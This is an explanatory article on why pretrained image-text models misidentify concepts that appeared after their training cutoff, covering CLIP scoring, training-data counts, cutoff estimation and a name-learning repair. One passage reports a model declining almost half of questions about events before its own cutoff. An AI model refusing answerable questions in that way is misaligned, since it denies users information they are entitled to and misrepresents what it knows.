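# How pretrained multimodal models fail on concepts that appear after training, and how to detect and repair the failure

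## What a frozen multimodal model knows, and what makes a concept new to it

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Its developers collect data up to some date (the training cutoff), adjust the network's numerical weights until it performs well on that data, and release the result. Most users then run it as a frozen model, meaning its weights no longer change. A frozen model has no information about products launched, diseases named or people who became famous after the cutoff unless someone includes that information with the question.

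The Xiaomi SU7 is a typical case. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, presented this electric sedan, its first car, on 28 December 2023 and began taking orders three months later. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the MMEVOKE test set, describes a model that was shown a photograph of the car and asked which company makes it. The model answered "Porsche", and nothing in the answer showed that it was wrong. The guess was reasonable, because Xiaomi had measured its design against the Porsche Taycan, an older electric sedan, and a Porsche is probably the closest match in data from before the launch.

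### Three kinds of model

How a model gets from the photograph to an answer depends on the kind of model. The simplest kind is the contrastive model, which scores how well a picture and a text go together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The score for a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

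At each training step, Radford and colleagues compared every image with every caption in a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders so that the N true pairs scored higher and the N² − N mismatched ones scored lower. The model had no other training signal, so it places the word "car" near pictures of cars only because the two often appeared together.

Once trained, the model can sort pictures into categories that nobody prepared it for, a procedure with the name zero-shot classification. The user writes a list of K labels and puts each into a sentence; *Generative Models* (2026) gives "A photo of a {object}" as the usual template. For an image x and a label c, the cosine similarity is

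$$\cos(x,c)=\frac{E_{\mathrm{im}}(x)\cdot E_{\mathrm{text}}(c)}{|E_{\mathrm{im}}(x)|\,|E_{\mathrm{text}}(c)|}$$

where the two E's are the image and text embeddings. A function known as the softmax then converts the K similarities into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(x,c)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\,s\cos(x,j)}}$$

The multiplier s is learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses 100 in its formula. A multiplier that large turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with "Porsche", 0.25 with "Tesla" and 0.24 with "BMW" (invented numbers). The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%.

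CLIP accepts a name that never appeared in a training caption without raising an error. Its text encoder splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152, and it can build "Xiaomi SU7" from those pieces. The user can therefore add the car to the list of labels and get a score for it, but the name's embedding may not be near the embeddings of photographs of the car.

A multimodal assistant answers questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual design as an image encoder and a language model connected by an alignment module, or adapter, which is often a small network. The adapter converts the image encoder's output into vectors like those the language model normally receives for words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes a reply. The image encoder (frequently CLIP's) therefore encodes what a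 thing looks like, while the language model stores most facts about it. The connection between the two depends on the adapter and the image-text pairs used to train it.

Image generators turn text into pictures. Many of them, including Stable Diffusion, use a method called diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise, guided by the caption's embedding. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the embedding of the user's request. Other generators build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. In both designs, the result depends on the pictures that accompanied similar words in training and on any reference images the user attaches.

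### Four ways for a concept to be new

To recognise a thing by name or to draw it, any of these models needs the name, the look and a connection between them. A model "knows" a concept when it has all three. People who complain that a model doesn't know something rarely say which part is missing, but the repair depends a good deal on which one it is.

Sometimes only the name is new. In November 2022 the World Health Organization adopted "mpox" to replace "monkeypox", but the rash looks the same. A contrastive model with an earlier cutoff may well match photographs of the rash to "monkeypox" but score "mpox" more or less arbitrarily. In that case, putting "monkeypox" back on the label list is probably enough.

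A concept's appearance can be new to a model even when its name, or at least a description of it, is not. Xiaomi announced in March 2021 that it would make cars but did not present one until the end of 2023. A language model with a 2022 cutoff could have been trained on a fair amount of text about Xiaomi's plans, but no image encoder of that date could have learned the car's shape. For a model from 2023, both the name "SU7" and the finished car's appearance are new, though the model has learned "Xiaomi" as the name of a phone maker.

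The failure is harder to spot when the model has learned both a concept's name and its appearance but cannot connect them. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) produced this case deliberately in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant with seven billion parameters, after removing a few everyday concepts, including pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the image-text pairs used to connect its image encoder to its language model. The encoder had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in numbered categories, and had never been trained on captions. It could distinguish pizza from other things, but only the language model had the word "pizza" and many facts about it.

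On about 100 test images per concept, this assistant mentioned the missing concept 21.5% of the time, while the same design with the full training data did so 87.3% of the time. The assistant described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust and an umbrella as a colorful kite, though it identified a toothbrush correctly. In a much smaller captioning model, the rate dropped from 84.0% to 1.2%.

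The adapter seems to rely partly on memorized training pairs, with only a limited ability to work out pairs it hasn't seen. Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models will not fix this by themselves, because pictures and sentences carry different information, and two things that are close together in one may be far apart in the other. The improvement from 1.2% to 21.5% is slightly at odds with that argument, but the larger experiment also used a different image encoder, language model and training recipe, so we can't tell whether size helped.

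Outside such experiments, pairing is a matter of degree. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counts how often captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, mention different kinds of concept. On average, a given colour appears in 2.16% of captions, a given object in 1.63% and a given type of post-processing in 0.0118%. Two CLIP-style models trained on this collection did better on animals and objects than on traits and emotions, which captions mention less often. Emotions may also be harder to recognise in a photograph, so this is weaker evidence than the deletion experiment. It still suggests that a concept can be visible in the training images but remain partly new to the model because few captions mention it.

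Finally, a known thing can change. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) found that web pictures in the category "mask" shifted from masquerade masks to surgical and protective ones as the pandemic arrived. A model trained before 2020 had very likely seen surgical masks too, but the kind it associates with the word "mask" alone is out of date. Products also change, on a smaller scale. In March 2026 Xiaomi began building a restyled SU7 under the old name, so even a model that had learned the earlier version became slightly out of date.

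### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

A bicycle half hidden behind a van belongs in none of these groups. The model's training data included the word "bicycle" and many images of bicycles paired with it, but the model may still miss this one. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Its photographs come from public collections of everyday and street scenes. The objects belong to ordinary categories, but are either incidental to the scene or appear in an odd or degraded form.

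To find them, Lin and colleagues ran CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2, on pairs of images and categories. They selected pairs where the object's correct category scored very low or scored below another category, and people then checked samples of these pairs. Pairs that were difficult for both models went into a hard set, and pairs that were difficult for only one went into an easier set. The test includes two questions about each object, whether the image contains it and whether the image does not contain it, so a tendency to answer yes doesn't improve a model's score.

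GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91.95% of questions correctly on ordinary pairs, 73.37% on the easier set and 65.13% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. The version of Google's Gemini in the same test fell from 91.12% to 63.54%. Both models are old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. Part of the drop also comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, uses a CLIP image encoder, so it would be expected to do poorly on pictures chosen because CLIP did badly on them.

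Lin and colleagues call their items "semantic" out-of-distribution data, which can mislead. By the definitions they quote, a semantic shift introduces categories that were absent from training, while a covariate shift keeps the categories and changes how things look. Their bicycles and pedestrians fit the covariate definition much better. The difference matters to someone who maintains a system, because retrieving an article about bicycles won't help a model that failed to detect the bicycle behind the van.

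### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The term "out-of-distribution", usually shortened to OOD, causes more confusion than any other in this field, because researchers use it for two different things.

In the older sense, an input is OOD if it is unlike the model's training data. This is the sense that applies to the SU7. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) uses the term this way for concepts absent from the pretraining data of CLIP and similar models, and describes a collapse in the match between image and text for those concepts.

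The other sense depends on a list of labels. In their 2024 survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues argue that the older definition does not suit CLIP, whose knowledge is so broad that the limits of its training data no longer define the task. For CLIP-based detection, they therefore count an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of what was in the training data. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) still defines OOD images as those whose labels are not on the known list.

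Suppose a camera at the entrance to a car park uses a CLIP model from 2021 to classify whatever enters as "car", "van" or "motorcycle". An SU7 drives in. CLIP's training data stop in 2020, so the SU7 is OOD in the older sense. It is in-distribution in the label-list sense, because it is plainly a car and "car" is on the list, so a detector should not flag it. A horse would be the reverse case, since CLIP's training data include many horses but the list has no label for one. If the operator changes the list to "Porsche", "Tesla" and "BMW", the SU7 becomes OOD in the label-list sense as well, although neither the car nor the model has changed.

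A good score on a CLIP-based OOD benchmark is poor evidence that a detector will catch new concepts, because CLIP's training data probably included most of the concepts the benchmark treats as unknown. Miyai and colleagues explain that the common benchmark treats ImageNet's categories as known and takes its unknown images from other existing datasets, while the harder versions split ImageNet's own categories into known and unknown groups.

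### Why the wrong answer comes out confident

In a contrastive model, the softmax explains most of this. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed labels, with no share for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the similarities, not on how high the similarities are. If all three cosines in the earlier example were 0.10 lower, the photograph would match every label much worse, but "Porsche" would still get 84%.

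*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs. It may label an airplane as one of the two with high confidence if the airplane happens to share a feature that distinguishes them. High confidence means only that one label fits much better than the other, so the input may still be unfamiliar.

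Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, showed it dogs, and found that its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the training examples scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP would have no trouble with dogs because it learned from a far wider range of pictures. But it is in roughly the same position as that small classifier when it sees a car released after its training cutoff, because nothing in its training led it to develop features that distinguish an SU7 from a Taycan.

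An assistant has more freedom because it can generate the sentence "I don't recognise this car". But it also generates each word according to its probability, and the image encoder and adapter produce a representation similar to those of many captioned Porsche photos. Unless its training rewarded admitting ignorance in similar situations, the assistant is more likely to name a known maker.

An image generator normally has no way to signal that a concept is new to it. Given a request for a Xiaomi SU7, a generator with a 2022 cutoff embeds the name, runs all its denoising steps and returns a picture, most likely of a glossy sedan with another company's headlights. A user who has never seen the real car can't tell from the picture that anything is wrong.

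## Checking whether a concept was in the training data

A frozen model gives little sign that a concept is new to it, so the most direct check is to look at its training data. Sometimes the date of the data is enough. LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, dates from 2021, so it cannot contain photographs of the Xiaomi SU7, a later car. Searching the data is more useful for things that existed before the cutoff but may have been rare online, such as a regional dish or a small manufacturer's aircraft. Counting the examples helps in these cases, because a model trained on five examples of something usually recognises it less well than a model trained on five thousand.

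### Counting in an open training set

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in five public training sets, the smallest with 3 million pairs and the largest with 400 million. They took the concepts from 27 existing tests, using category names from classification tests and nouns from the captions and prompts of the others. Their procedure has three steps:

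1. Index the captions. Software picks out the nouns and reduces words to their dictionary form, so "umbrellas" counts as "umbrella". The index lists, for each word, every pair whose caption contains it. A name of several words counts as present if the caption contains all of them, in any order.
2. Tag the images. An open-set tagger is a model that takes any list of concepts and estimates the probability that a picture shows each one. Udandarao and colleagues used a tagger called RAM++, gave it a short description of each concept written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag when the probability reached 0.7.
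3. Intersect the two lists. In the pairs that remain, the caption names the concept and the picture shows it. The number of these pairs is the concept's matched count.

For LAION-400M, tagging took 2,070 hours on one GPU machine and indexing took 7,200 hours on one server. Someone checking a single concept can avoid most of this work and still get the same matched count by searching the captions as plain text and tagging only the images whose captions match.

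### What the counts predict

Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance rose by roughly equal steps each time the count was ten times larger, a pattern known as the log-linear trend. For classification it amounts to

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} f$$

where f is the matched count and b is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase. The values of a and b depend on the model and its training set. Here is the average accuracy of two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on CC-12M (12 million pairs) and the other on LAION-400M:

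| Matched pairs in the training set | CC-12M model | LAION-400M model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The count grows about a thousandfold from the 1–10 row to the bottom row. Over that range, the LAION-400M model gains 18.6 points, or 6.2 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a ten-point gain takes about 40 times as many matched pairs, so a concept with 100 pairs would need about 4,000. The CC-12M model gains 10.5 points for each tenfold increase, so the same gain would take about 900 pairs.

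This estimate is rough because each row contains different concepts and the steps are uneven. The LAION-400M model gains 4 or 5 points in each of the first two steps and more than 9 in the last.

A count of zero from this procedure is weak evidence that a concept was absent from the training data. Concepts with a count of zero (the top row) do clearly worse than concepts with a few examples in the CC-12M model, but about as well in the LAION-400M model. Two other models trained on LAION-400M do slightly better on the zero-count concepts. Some of these concepts were probably in the data but missed, because a strict tagging threshold rejects some true examples. A model can also get an unfamiliar concept right by elimination, when every other label on the list fits worse.

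The trend was weaker for image generators, and human ratings from an earlier study did not follow it consistently. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran their own small study. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate headshots of 360 public figures, and six volunteers compared these with real photographs. The likenesses improved with the logarithm of how often the person was mentioned in captions.

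Models might do well on frequent concepts only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on a 200-million-pair version of LAION with the 50 million pairs most similar to test images removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the model still did better on more frequent concepts, so near-copies can't be the whole explanation. The trend also held for a model trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of web data. Neither result rules out the possibility that rare concepts are simply harder to recognize, since many of them are bird species or aircraft variants that most people couldn't tell apart.

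The same problem affects "Let It Wag!", the test set that Udandarao and colleagues built from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M. The median concept in the set has about 98 matched pairs, so it tests rare concepts, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle new ones. The set has about 130,000 pictures of things like the wormsnake and the Cassin's finch. The LAION-400M model in the table scores 67.0% on ImageNet and 39.1% on "Let It Wag!". Larger models lose less. Among models trained on the two billion pairs of LAION-2B, one with 151 million parameters drops 25 points and one with 2.5 billion drops 17.

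### Does the trend still hold?

The newest of the 34 models date from 2023, but later work on CLIP-style models mostly supports the trend. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same trend in LAION-400M and came closer to showing cause and effect. A model whose training drew more heavily on rare concepts recognised them better than a comparison model that processed twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common ones.

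Models seem to have much less trouble with new combinations of familiar things. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test photographs whose objects had each appeared in training but never all together. CLIP models found the right photograph for a caption about as often as for combinations seen in training, and the average frequency of the individual objects in the training data predicted success.

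*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. CLIP's accuracy on an object in the paper's synthetic images depended strongly on how often pretraining captions mentioned that object together with the other things in the picture, with an accuracy gap of 18%. The two studies used different tasks and pictures, and the synthetic images are probably the harsher test because everyday photographs mostly combine things that plausibly belong together.

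Much less evidence exists about current assistants because their developers rarely publish the training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used word counts from Google Books as a substitute and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL were better at recognising emotions with common names. That fits the trend, but word counts in books are a poor guide to how many captioned pictures a model has processed.

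### How a count goes wrong

Names made of ordinary words produce counts that are too high. Apple announced the Vision Pro headset in 2023, but a search for captions containing both "vision" and "pro" would return plenty of older pictures, many of them presumably of spectacles and sports goggles. Searching for the exact phrase is safer, and Udandarao and colleagues did this for people's names. An exact search can miss other spellings and names in other scripts, so it is worth running both searches and looking at some of the pictures that only one of them finds.

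A new meaning for an old word is harder to filter out. Meta's social network Threads opened in 2023, and every earlier caption containing "threads" is about something else, usually sewing. Udandarao and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their two smallest training sets, where accuracy dipped on the most frequent concepts instead of continuing to rise. Many of the words for those concepts, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", have several meanings.

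The image tagger, RAM++, should remove most false matches of this kind, but it is also a frozen model, released in 2023. Given a description of the SU7, it might well tag photographs of the Porsche Taycan as the SU7, producing a count above zero for a car that did not yet exist. For anything newer than the tagger, a person has to check the matched pictures.

Counts can also be too low because captions often don't name what the picture shows. Udandarao and colleagues compared the concepts they found in each image with those in its caption. The two had no concept in common in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36.5% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs. When they checked 200 pairs from each set by hand, they got 7.0% and 40.5%. People also tend to leave out whatever seems obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that only about 0.2% of LAION captions contain anything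 a model could use to learn about time, such as whether a photograph shows the moment before a game.

For these reasons, it is better to keep the caption count, the image count and the matched count separate. Many pictures with few matching captions suggest that the model has learned what the concept looks like but not what it is called, while many captions with few pictures suggest the reverse. A caption search alone, like the vocabulary check used for the LAION-Beyond test set in the next section, shows only whether the name appeared.

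### When the training set is closed

OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data, and most developers of assistants don't release theirs. For older concepts, counts from a public dataset can partly substitute for counts from the unreleased data, since Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of four public datasets. For recent concepts, the check should start with the developer's published cutoff date.

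That date can mean different things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a product page, lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026 for that model, but the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025. Where a developer gives no date, the release date is a safe upper limit for the knowledge in the weights, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, though hidden instructions that the developer adds later can supply newer facts. An assistant's image encoder may also be much older than the published date suggests, for example if it comes from the original CLIP.

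Even an accurate date can mislead, because a model's knowledge may effectively end earlier. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define the effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them:

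$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model learned, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. The method needs these probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

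RedPajama, an open language model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and traced the gap to web crawls. A crawl from 2023 still contains many old copies of Wikipedia text, and deduplication software misses copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The TiC-CLIP study found that filtering image-text data for quality may also favour older material.

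People have also had little time to write about a recent launch or post pictures of it before developers collect the training data. By the log-linear trend, a few dozen captioned photographs don't help much. Waiting for the next model may not solve this for obscure things. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested how well 36 language models recognise names, concludes that being in the training data is necessary but far from sufficient.

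### Asking the model

The remaining check is closed-book questioning, which means asking the model about dated facts without search or documents and finding the date after which its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and an algorithm that finds sudden drops in answer quality. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits a curve with a high level, a decline and a low level, and takes the first month at the low level as the boundary.

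| Model | Developer's cutoff | Measured drop or boundary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (data) | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
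| GPT-6-Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The published date can thus be too late or too early. The boundary for Haiku 4.5 is uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most results fell between July 2024 and April 2025. Accuracy can also decline slowly. Claude Haiku 5.5 began to get worse on facts from October 2025 and reached its low level only on facts from June 2026, roughly as expected if its training data contained little about recent months.

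Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured. Refusals can also mislead, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events even when it has some of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, all before its published cutoff.

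Questions about a particular concept are better evidence of whether a model was trained on it than any general cutoff date, but their wording matters. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested language models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which replaced many place names. Most models that had learned about the reform still answered with the old map unless the question mentioned the reform. Questions that mention it therefore overstate how well a model would answer a user who types an old address. It is best to ask both ways and record the answers separately.

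Testing an assistant that works with pictures takes a few more questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses a sequence that is easy to copy. The tester first asks a factual question about the thing in the picture, but shows a blank white image instead. If the assistant still answers correctly, the question gives the answer away. The tester then shows the real picture and asks what the thing is, and finally repeats the factual question with the name included. An assistant that answers the factual question correctly only when given the name knows the facts but can't retrieve them from the picture.

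This appears to be common. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), an average of 76.3% of four assistants' wrong answers came from failing to recognise the thing in the image. The assistants answered most of those questions correctly once they had the name, so a text-only quiz would have missed these failures. FIKA-Bench, which a later section covers, also uses a closed-book filter to find out what assistants can answer before they search.

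## Finding where recognition breaks and repairing the link between image and name

A model that misidentifies a new car may be failing in one of three places. Its image encoder may give the car nearly the same embedding as an older car. Its text side may have no usable embedding for the new name. Or the model may represent the picture and the name well enough but not connect them. The user gets a wrong name in every case, but the repairs differ. Adding a new label won't help if the image encoder gives both cars the same embedding, and improving that encoder does little when the text encoder never learned the name.

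### A test for each fault

To test the image encoder, leave text out of it. Collect twenty or so photographs each of the new thing and its closest lookalikes, compute their embeddings, and have a clustering algorithm such as k-means sort them into as many groups as there are things. Then pair each group with one thing so that as many photographs as possible match. The share that match is the clustering accuracy:

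$$\text{clustering accuracy}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i=\pi(k_i)\,\right]$$

Here n is the number of photographs, y_i is what photograph i shows, k_i is its group, and π is a one-to-one pairing of groups with things.

If Xiaomi SU7s and Porsche Taycans end up mixed in the same groups, the encoder probably can't tell them apart. But the score can be misleadingly high or low. SU7 photographs from a single press shoot may cluster because they share a studio background, and photographs in very different styles may group by style instead of by car. In doubtful cases, a better test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of a few labelled photographs and tested on others. Unlike clustering, it uses labels, which help it find the differences between the two cars.

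One can test the name by running zero-shot classification with it among the candidate labels and comparing the accuracy with that for familiar things of the same kind. If the photographs cluster well but the model rarely picks the right name, the name's embedding is in the wrong place. An older name, an English spelling or a short description is also worth trying. If one of these works, the model already associates the thing with those words.

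Researchers can test the link between image and name separately in an assistant, because its language model learned mostly from text. They can't do this in a contrastive model such as CLIP, because its text encoder learned everything from captioned pictures. To test an assistant, they ask the language model about the concept in words alone, and test the image encoder by clustering or with a linear probe. If both pass and the assistant still can't name the concept in a photograph, the link is at fault. The image encoder tests require an open model. For a closed assistant, the blank-image sequence from the previous section is about the best option.

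### Concepts whose names were missing from the captions

In *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the clustering and zero-shot tests on the 998 concepts in their LAION-Beyond test set. Of these, 674 are "absent" concepts, whose names do not appear in the captions of LAION-400M, and 324 are "present" concepts, whose names do. The test set has 106,052 images of absent concepts and 51,330 of present ones.

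To find absent names, the team gave GPT-4 the names in a domain that were present in the dataset, asked it for others, and kept those missing from the dataset's list of words and phrases. For wildlife they checked species names from iNaturalist, a site where people post photographs of plants and animals. For Pokémon they checked the official list of creatures. They mainly tested a version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on LAION-400M.

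The table gives accuracy in percent for each domain. The last column gives accuracy on the absent concepts after the repair described below, with four labelled images per concept.

| Domain | Clustering, present | Clustering, absent | Zero-shot, present | Zero-shot, absent | Absent, after name learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 40.27 | 37.27 | 41.66 | 19.70 | 51.77 |
| Architecture | 91.04 | 81.06 | 48.60 | 22.49 | 88.03 |
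| Attire | 82.09 | 68.92 | 64.57 | 16.18 | 80.47 |
| Folk art | 78.02 | 76.60 | 49.67 | 27.07 | 86.23 |
| Food | 81.72 | 80.65 | 56.93 | 8.88 | 90.85 |
| Insects and spiders | 50.44 | 48.30 | 33.28 | 16.86 | 65.03 |
| Landmarks | 93.01 | 86.39 | 93.41 | 25.65 | 95.57 |
| Plants and fungi | 55.71 | 53.17 | 33.71 | 15.71 | 63.85 |
| Pokémon | 34.07 | 35.80 | 58.58 | 15.47 | 77.88 |
| Average | 68.15 | 63.13 | 53.38 | 18.67 | 77.74 |

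Average clustering accuracy is only five points lower for absent concepts than for present ones, while zero-shot accuracy is almost 35 points lower. The image encoder separates absent concepts nearly as well as present ones, so the problem is mostly with the names.

The comparison is a little unfair to the absent concepts because there are about twice as many of them, and a longer list of labels gives the model more chances to be wrong. Chen and colleagues try to correct for this by multiplying each accuracy by that group's share of the concepts. This shrinks the gap between the averages in the table from 35 points to about 5. But the correction is very crude, because doubling the number of labels rarely halves accuracy. Clustering also gets harder with more classes, and it drops by only five points, so the longer list probably explains only a small part of the zero-shot gap.

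A more serious problem is that many of the names counted as absent are foreign spellings of familiar things, including the Chinese word for baguette, the Russian word for paella and the ancient Greek name of the Acropolis of Athens. Chen and colleagues write that they also checked English versions of such names, but it is hard to believe that 400 million web captions never mention paella. Of the 53 absent foods, 46 have names in a non-Latin script, compared with 12 of the 27 present foods. LAION-400M is mostly English, which probably explains why food has the lowest zero-shot accuracy in the table. This is the same fault as with "mpox" and "monkeypox", and adding English names such as "baguette" to the list would probably fix much of it.

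Like any caption search, the check also can't show that the pictures were missing from the training data. OpenCLIP's image encoder very likely trained on many photographs of the Acropolis, so its good clustering of landmarks is weak evidence of how well it would cluster photographs of a building finished last year.

Pokémon is the domain closest to the SU7 case. Of its 89 absent creatures, 78 come from games released in 2022 or later, too late to appear in LAION-400M. For nearly all of these, both the name and the look are new. The encoder still clusters the absent creatures slightly better than the present ones, although zero-shot accuracy falls from 58.58% on present creatures to 15.47% on absent ones. A frozen encoder can evidently separate some things that did not exist when it was trained. However, designers draw these creatures to be distinctive, and two similar sedans are harder to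 tell apart.

### Does more data help?

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger training sets will not fix the mismatch between images and names. They repeated the zero-shot test with models trained on LAION-2B and LAION-5B, each time dropping any previously absent concept whose name appeared in the larger set. With LAION-2B, the absent and present concepts scored about the same before the correction for list length. With LAION-5B, the absent concepts scored clearly higher, with or without the correction.

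The LAION-5B result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If missing names caused the failures, concepts with missing names should not score higher than the others. A likelier explanation is that the groups changed. A larger dataset contains more names, so fewer concepts remain absent, and a shorter list of labels makes the test easier. LAION-5B also has captions in many languages, which probably removed most of the foreign spellings from the absent group. One later experiment reports LAION-5B results for only four domains: animals, insects and spiders, plants and fungi, and Pokémon. We can't tell from scores on such different lists whether more data helps.

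In a separate experiment on Pokémon, which compared six CLIP-type models of different sizes and with different training sets, zero-shot performance hardly improved with model size. This is better evidence, but for a narrower claim. Even a very large dataset can't contain a creature that didn't exist when the data was collected. This result doesn't conflict with the log-linear trend in the previous section.

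### Learning a name from a few pictures

The repair that Chen and colleagues propose changes only the name. A text encoder starts from a table that holds one vector for each piece of text in its vocabulary. Name learning adds an entry for the new concept and trains that entry alone, until captions containing the name land near the right pictures. The steps are:

1. Freeze the image encoder, the text encoder and the vectors of all existing words.
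2. Create new tokens for the name, even if it consists of familiar words, so that training "Iron Thorns" doesn't change "iron". Take the starting vectors from a language model. Chen and colleagues used BERT, which dates from 2018.
3. Collect a few captioned images of each new concept. The experiments used between 1 and 16, with captions that an assistant wrote and people checked.
4. Make extra captions by swapping contexts between similar concepts. A caption for one garment, such as "People are dressed in ...", can serve for another, but a caption about an animal can't.
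5. Adjust the new vectors to lower the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small.

The loss is the image half of the one that trained CLIP. For a batch of M images x_i with captions t_i, it is

$$L(e)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(x_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\,s\cos(x_i,\,t_j)}}$$

where the e in L(e) stands for the new name vectors inside the captions, and s is the same multiplier as in zero-shot classification. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own caption out of all the captions in the batch. Computing how to change the vectors means working backwards through the frozen text encoder, so the method needs the model's weights. A service that returns only finished embeddings is not enough.

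The theory in the paper's supplement assumes that every caption in a batch is about a different concept. The method works well even though the published settings seem to break this assumption. Each concept has four images, and one batch holds all four, so for each image, the captions of the other three count as wrong answers.

The next table compares name learning with two common alternatives, again with four images per concept. "Combined list" is the accuracy on all images when the list includes both absent and present names.

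| Method | What it trains | Absent | Present | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP unchanged | Nothing | 18.67 | 53.38 | 24.7 |
| CoOp (prompt tuning) | The words around the name | 58.34 | 38.24 | 40.8 |
| CLIP-Adapter | A small layer after the image encoder | 68.69 | 46.73 | 53.2 |
| Name learning | The new name's vectors | 77.74 | 53.38 | 60.72 |

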